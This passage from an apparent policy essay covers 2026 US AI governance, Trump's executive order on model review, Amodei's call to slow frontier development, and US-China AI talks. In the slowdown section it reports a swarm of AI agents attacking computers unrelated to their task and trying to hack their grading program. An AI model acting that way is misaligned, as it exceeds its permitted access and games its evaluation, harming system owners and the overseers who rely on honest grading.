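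Some of Biden's approach survived. The Trump administration kept the institute his government had set up to test advanced models, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By late May 2026, the Commerce Department had announced agreements with leading companies to let the centre test their models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

### A promise about nuclear weapons

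On 16 November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the US-China Commission asked Congress for a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. An American official could support both, because the agreement had no effect on who would build AGI first.

The promise required no change in American policy either. The Pentagon had already committed, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keeping a human involved in any decision to launch. China had not, so the Americans gained something. But the two leaders arranged no inspections, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a country had automated part of its launch procedure.

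The agreement is also weak evidence that recent warnings about AI are effective. People had worried since the Cold War that a computer might start a nuclear war by mistake, and neither president had much to gain from giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Three state laws

State governments have gone further than Congress. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which was also written by Scott Wiener. SB 53 makes companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require safety tests before release. The risks covered include a model evading its developer's control and causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage.

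New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

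Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company is keeping the promises in its published safety plan.

In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state rules on AI, arguing that the country was competing with its adversaries and that a patchwork of state rules would hold companies back. His later order on AI security builds on that one, according to Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026). New York and Illinois passed their laws anyway. Governors aren't responsible for the balance of power with China, which may make the race argument easier for them to resist. The laws were also easier to accept because they mostly require companies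 to disclose their precautions and let them decide how fast to build.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In the spring of 2026, federal officials began drafting an order on the most powerful models after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited its release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the order.

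Most of the draft concerned the government's own computers. The draft also invited developers to let officials examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, so that people could fix the flaws the model found. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Taking part was voluntary, and a separate clause ruled out any compulsory licence. The commentary *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* calls the draft a weaker replacement for the reporting rules that Trump had revoked.

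The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI on Thursday 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that he hadn't liked parts of the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

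Others explained the postponement differently. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people with knowledge of the matter who said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes their success in derailing the order partly to allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster development.

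The race argument seems to have come up in private as well as in public. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. That counts against the idea that Trump thought of China only when reporters asked him for a reason. But these reports rely on anonymous sources, and someone who dislikes regulation would probably welcome any argument against it.

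Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the ceremony. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the signed version was nearly identical to the shelved one, except that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The American lead over China can't have changed much in 12 days, so the race argument was not strong enough to stop the order, though it may well have helped to shorten the review.

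The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about hackers and foreign adversaries. It does not mention AI escaping human control, and it commits the government to rapidly deploying "the best and most secure technology". Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex".

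Landau-Taylor might have predicted Thierer's complaint. The order gives the NSA an early look at the models that are best at breaking into computers, and the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models, but a warning that they were dangerous still helped an intelligence agency get access to them sooner.

The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for leading AI companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft went no further.

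### The call for a slowdown

The warnings became much more demanding in September. On the 12th, a few days after Jacob Coxon made his resignation from Anthropic public, the company's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

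He didn't want companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety work. Anthropic committed itself to doing this at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
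- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while recognizing how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei said the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers now had plenty to learn, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also promised that the United States would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

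Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also names leaders at Google as supporters. So the call came from fierce competitors who knew the technology well. Critics still had reason to question their motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can help whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf also did not think the industry should regulate itself.

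Trump replied the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

He therefore used the claim about AI's power to answer the claim about its danger. But he had made much the same argument in May, so he can't have got the idea from the September warnings. Those warnings failed to persuade him, but there is no sign that he responded to them with new measures to speed up AI.

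Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, told the company leaders that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. That was a fair challenge to people who were themselves setting the pace of development. But he ignored the legal problem Amodei had raised, and a company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others. Coxon wanted America and China to slow down together, since otherwise America would only "risk running the same race with China".

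In Congress, the danger affected what people said more than what they did. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but also warned against losing the American edge. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development. Neither proposed a specific rule. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, and that the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them.

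### Talks with China

Twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared, Xi arrived at the White House for a summit with Trump. The two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and their governments promised to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about machines far more capable than humans.

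According to China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The headline of *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) comes from Xi's remarks. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but he agreed to the alert channel.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings and expected the countries to keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC on the 20th that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according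 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

If Bessent described it accurately, this goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it could mean much less than it seems to, because a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and Bessent described no way to check. The alert channel was also vague just before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

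The channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and started attacking American networks, a quick message might stop Washington from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But a government that reports an accident also reveals something about how powerful its models have become. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make competitors take more risks, so each side may hesitate to report the incidents that matter most.

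The September warnings did not start the talks that closely followed them, though they may have made an agreement more attractive to both leaders. The two governments were reportedly already considering talks in the spring, soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos. Bessent had also discussed AI and trade with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, days before Xi's visit, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

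### Experiments on framing

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers choose at random who reads it. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Each person read either a nationalist article about AI, one about the risks of an arms race, one about humanity's common interests, or a neutral one. The researchers then asked whether America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

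People who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed more strongly with cooperating than with investing, which supports the view that warning of a shared danger encourages restraint. But support for one policy was hardly related to support for the other, and many people wanted both. Voters like these would let a president negotiate with China while racing against it, which is roughly what Trump has done.

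In a larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people to compare warnings of catastrophe with messages about AI's present harms and its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. The study measured concern, and people can be concerned about AI without wanting their country to build it more slowly.

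Neither study tested officials, who know more about China and have more to lose if they fall behind. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, did study politicians. They emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI and found that stories engaged them at least as well as expert information did. That suggests a vivid warning can get a legislator's attention. But the experiment measured engagement with the emails, so it doesn't show whether an official who reads about extinction will vote for a treaty or a crash programme.

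### What the measures cost in the race

Trump puts the American lead over China at about a year. On that estimate, a 90-day review would have used up a quarter of the lead, and the 30-day review in the signed order uses about a twelfth. Sebastian Raschka's comparison of public models put the lead at only three months, all of which a 90-day review would have used up. These figures overstate the loss, because a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

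Amodei was asking for far more. He hoped for an extra year or two, which would be at least as long as the US lead Trump estimated. The United States could then keep its lead only if China slowed down too or tighter chip controls held China back. That makes Trump's refusal easier to understand, even for someone who thinks he was wrong about the danger. The refusal also fits the two-state example, in which a state that believes its rival is racing may refuse to hold back alone.

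So far, American governments have accepted measures that set them back little in the AI race and rejected the one that might have set them back a lot. Company leaders have sometimes given up more. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most customers when it could have sold it to them, though the choice was voluntary and it could have reversed it.

The warnings of 2026 differed from earlier ones in that officials were responding to a demonstration, which, as with the atomic bomb, got more of their attention than predictions had. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules and had strong political reasons not to replace them, and China was still the rival. Yet within a few months of Mythos's appearance, he signed an order that Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* as a "fundamental shift". She writes that Mythos partly inspired the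 earlier draft. In a June essay, Amodei said that the evidence of AI's power and its risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months.

Politics may explain part of the change. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing compulsory. Voters in both parties were complaining about data centres, and congressional elections were due in November. Trump might have signed a voluntary order to please them even if he cared nothing about Mythos.

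The danger that changed policy was also familiar. Officials already had agencies, budgets and laws for dealing with hackers, and protecting American networks makes the country stronger in a contest with China, so they could act on the warning without giving up anything they wanted. By September, an incident had also supported the warnings about losing control of AI, but acting on those would have meant building more slowly, and the race argument prevailed.
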